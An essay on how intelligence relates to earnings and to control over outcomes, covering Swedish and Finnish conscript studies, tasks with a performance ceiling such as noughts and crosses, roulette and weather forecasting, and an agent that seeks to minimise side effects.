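Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, examined how intelligent people are at each level of pay, using the military test scores and later wages of about 59,000 Swedish men. According to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), a blog post that quotes their methods, the men took the test at 18 or 19, and the wages cover 11 years around age 40.

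Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Keuschnigg's university, Linköping (2023), the top 1% earned twice as much as the top 2% to 3%. So the largest differences in pay did not come with matching differences in measured ability.

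Luck could explain this. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Extremely skilled people do well, but they are rare and have little room to improve. Moderately skilled people are much more common, so the few who get lucky early fill most of the places at the top.

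This also means that a plateau doesn't show that more intelligence stops helping. Suppose a country has 100 geniuses and 10,000 people who are clever but not geniuses. One genius in ten becomes a top earner, and so does one clever person in a hundred. The top earners are then 10 geniuses and 100 clever people. The average ability of these 110 people is close to that of the clever group, even though being a genius makes someone ten times as likely to become a top earner.

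It isn't certain that the plateau exists outside Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, did a similar analysis of Finnish conscripts, with 336,000 men in his strictest sample. His curve looks remarkably like the Swedish one for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, it becomes steeper instead of flattening:

- Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test percentile of about 60.
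- Men at the 90th percentile of earnings had an average of about 68.
- The top 1% had an average of about 80, and 29% of them had the highest of the nine possible grades.

When Terviö instead sorted the men by test score, average earnings rose across the whole range of scores, and slightly faster near the top. Sorting by score is closer to what we want to know, because it shows how much more the most intelligent men earn.

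Terviö calls the reason for the difference between the countries a mystery. He suggests that Sweden may draw the line between wages and investment income differently, or that Sweden's future top earners may have put less effort into the test. The Finnish data replace each wage in the top 1% with that group's median, so they can't show a decline among the very highest earners. But this limitation doesn't explain why Finnish ability keeps rising between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

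Terviö's Finnish paper is a preliminary draft, while the Swedish paper is published. But the Finnish sample is much larger, and Terviö found the same shape with several measures of ability. The safest conclusion is that intelligence raises people's chances of earning a lot, but a high income is weak evidence of great intelligence, since many top earners in both countries have fairly ordinary scores. Intelligence may matter more for tasks that depend less on other people. Terviö cites a study of Finnish patents in which about 7% of the men with the highest scores on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

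### Differences larger than those between people

Yudkowsky replies that evidence like this covers only the differences between humans, which are small compared with those between humans and other minds. This is why he asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

The size of a correlation depends on how much people vary. The correlation between intelligence and income would rise from 0.2 to about 0.9 if the spread of intelligence were ten times as wide, each additional point still raised income by as much as it does now, and everything else varied as it does now. So intelligence could have very large effects outside the human range even if the correlation among people is small.

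But the calculation assumes the disputed claim that each additional point keeps its value. The chimpanzee comparison shows only that intelligence far below the human level gives much less control over events. Yudkowsky's reply therefore means that neither his critics nor his supporters can use the income studies to show how much extra control superhuman intelligence would bring.

A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* used the example of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the 20th century. The commenter argued that returns to intelligence don't seem to diminish much up to von Neumann's level, and that it would be surprising if they started to just above it. This is reasonable if nothing is special about his level. On some tasks, though, the task itself sets the limit, and a person of ordinary intelligence can already reach it.

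### Tasks with a ceiling

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) always ends in a draw if both players avoid mistakes, and most adults can learn to avoid them in an afternoon. Even a far more intelligent player can't beat someone who has learned this. If random moves would earn a draw against that opponent one time in 16, a draw represents 4 bits of optimization power, and no player can achieve more against them. A more intelligent player may still win more often against someone who makes mistakes, by choosing moves that lead to positions where mistakes are most likely.

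Checkers has the same ceiling but is much harder. By 2008 a program could play it provably correctly. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* had suggested that climbing a single hill takes less optimization power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if a random search would be equally unlikely to reach either. Yudkowsky replied that this seemed to imply that checkers, now that it was solved, requires no optimization power. He seems right to resist that conclusion, because a program that looks up the solution still reaches positions that random moves would rarely reach. But once two programs play perfectly, extra intelligence can only make one of them faster or let it use fewer resources.

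Another commenter arranged games by how much a player can influence them, from fair roulette, where the commenter considered intelligence useless, through blackjack to chess and Go. Intelligence has some use even in roulette, though. On a wheel with 37 pockets, the casino keeps an average of 2.7% of every bet, whatever the player chooses, but the size of the bets still matters. A player who wants to turn $100 into $200 will succeed 48.6% of the time by betting everything on red at once, but only about once in 224 attempts by betting $1 at a time on red until the money is either doubled or gone. No betting system can raise the chance to 50%.

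An intelligent person may also look for a way around the task. The mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a wearable computer in the early 1960s to time the roulette ball and predict roughly where it would land. Someone who just wants money could instead open a casino, given enough capital and a license. So a ceiling on one task limits an agent's control only if its goal depends on that task.

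Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are harder to get around. They follow definite laws, but small errors in measurement grow exponentially, so even a perfect reasoner can't forecast them far ahead. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log<sub>2</sub>(E/e)

where e is the error in the first measurement and E is the largest error you can accept. Suppose the error doubles every two days and the forecast becomes useless once it has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only another 20 days. The real atmosphere is probably worse, because errors at small scales grow faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

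Chaos limits plans made far in advance much more than it limits making corrections along the way. A driver can't predict the gusts of wind an hour from now but can stay on the road by correcting for each one as it comes. This requires fresh observations and enough force to act on them, so people can't currently steer a hurricane this way.

### An agent that wants little change

An agent can also have little effect on the world by choice. In a LessWrong discussion about whether to describe intelligent systems as "optimization processes", one commenter imagined an agent that has a task to do but also wants to keep everything else as it would have been without it. A more intelligent agent with the same goals would change the world less, because it would consider more ways to do the task and find one that disturbs less.

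Suppose two such agents each have to take a book from a crowded shelf. Getting the book matters most to them, and after that they want to move as few other things as possible. The clumsy agent gets the book but knocks over five vases, while the careful one moves nothing else. Suppose also that random movements would get the book once in 1,024 attempts. If half of those successful attempts would disturb no more than the clumsy agent did, the clumsy agent's result scores 11 bits. If only one in 1,024 of them would leave everything else in place, the careful agent's result scores 20 bits.

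This refutes any measure of intelligence based on how much an agent changes, because the clumsy agent changed six things and the careful one changed one. Yudkowsky's measure survives because it is based on how unlikely it is that the agent's preferences would be satisfied equally well by chance. Trevithick is the opposite case, since his engine changed a great deal but got him little of what he presumably wanted.

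A different problem arises when an agent's only goal is for the world to go on exactly as it would have without the agent. The agent can achieve this by doing nothing, as a stone does. If the baseline is what would happen in the agent's absence, both score zero bits, however intelligent the agent is. If the baseline is random movement, staying still may score many bits, but the stone scores just as many. As in noughts and crosses, very little intelligence is enough to achieve the best possible result. We can still measure what the agent could do if it had a different goal, but that would be a capacity it never uses.

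Keeping the world as it is now can be much more demanding. A museum guard has to deal with thieves, fires and leaking pipes, any of which would change the collection if nobody acted. Visitors notice less when the guard does the job well, but without a guard the collection may be very unlikely to survive fifty years intact.
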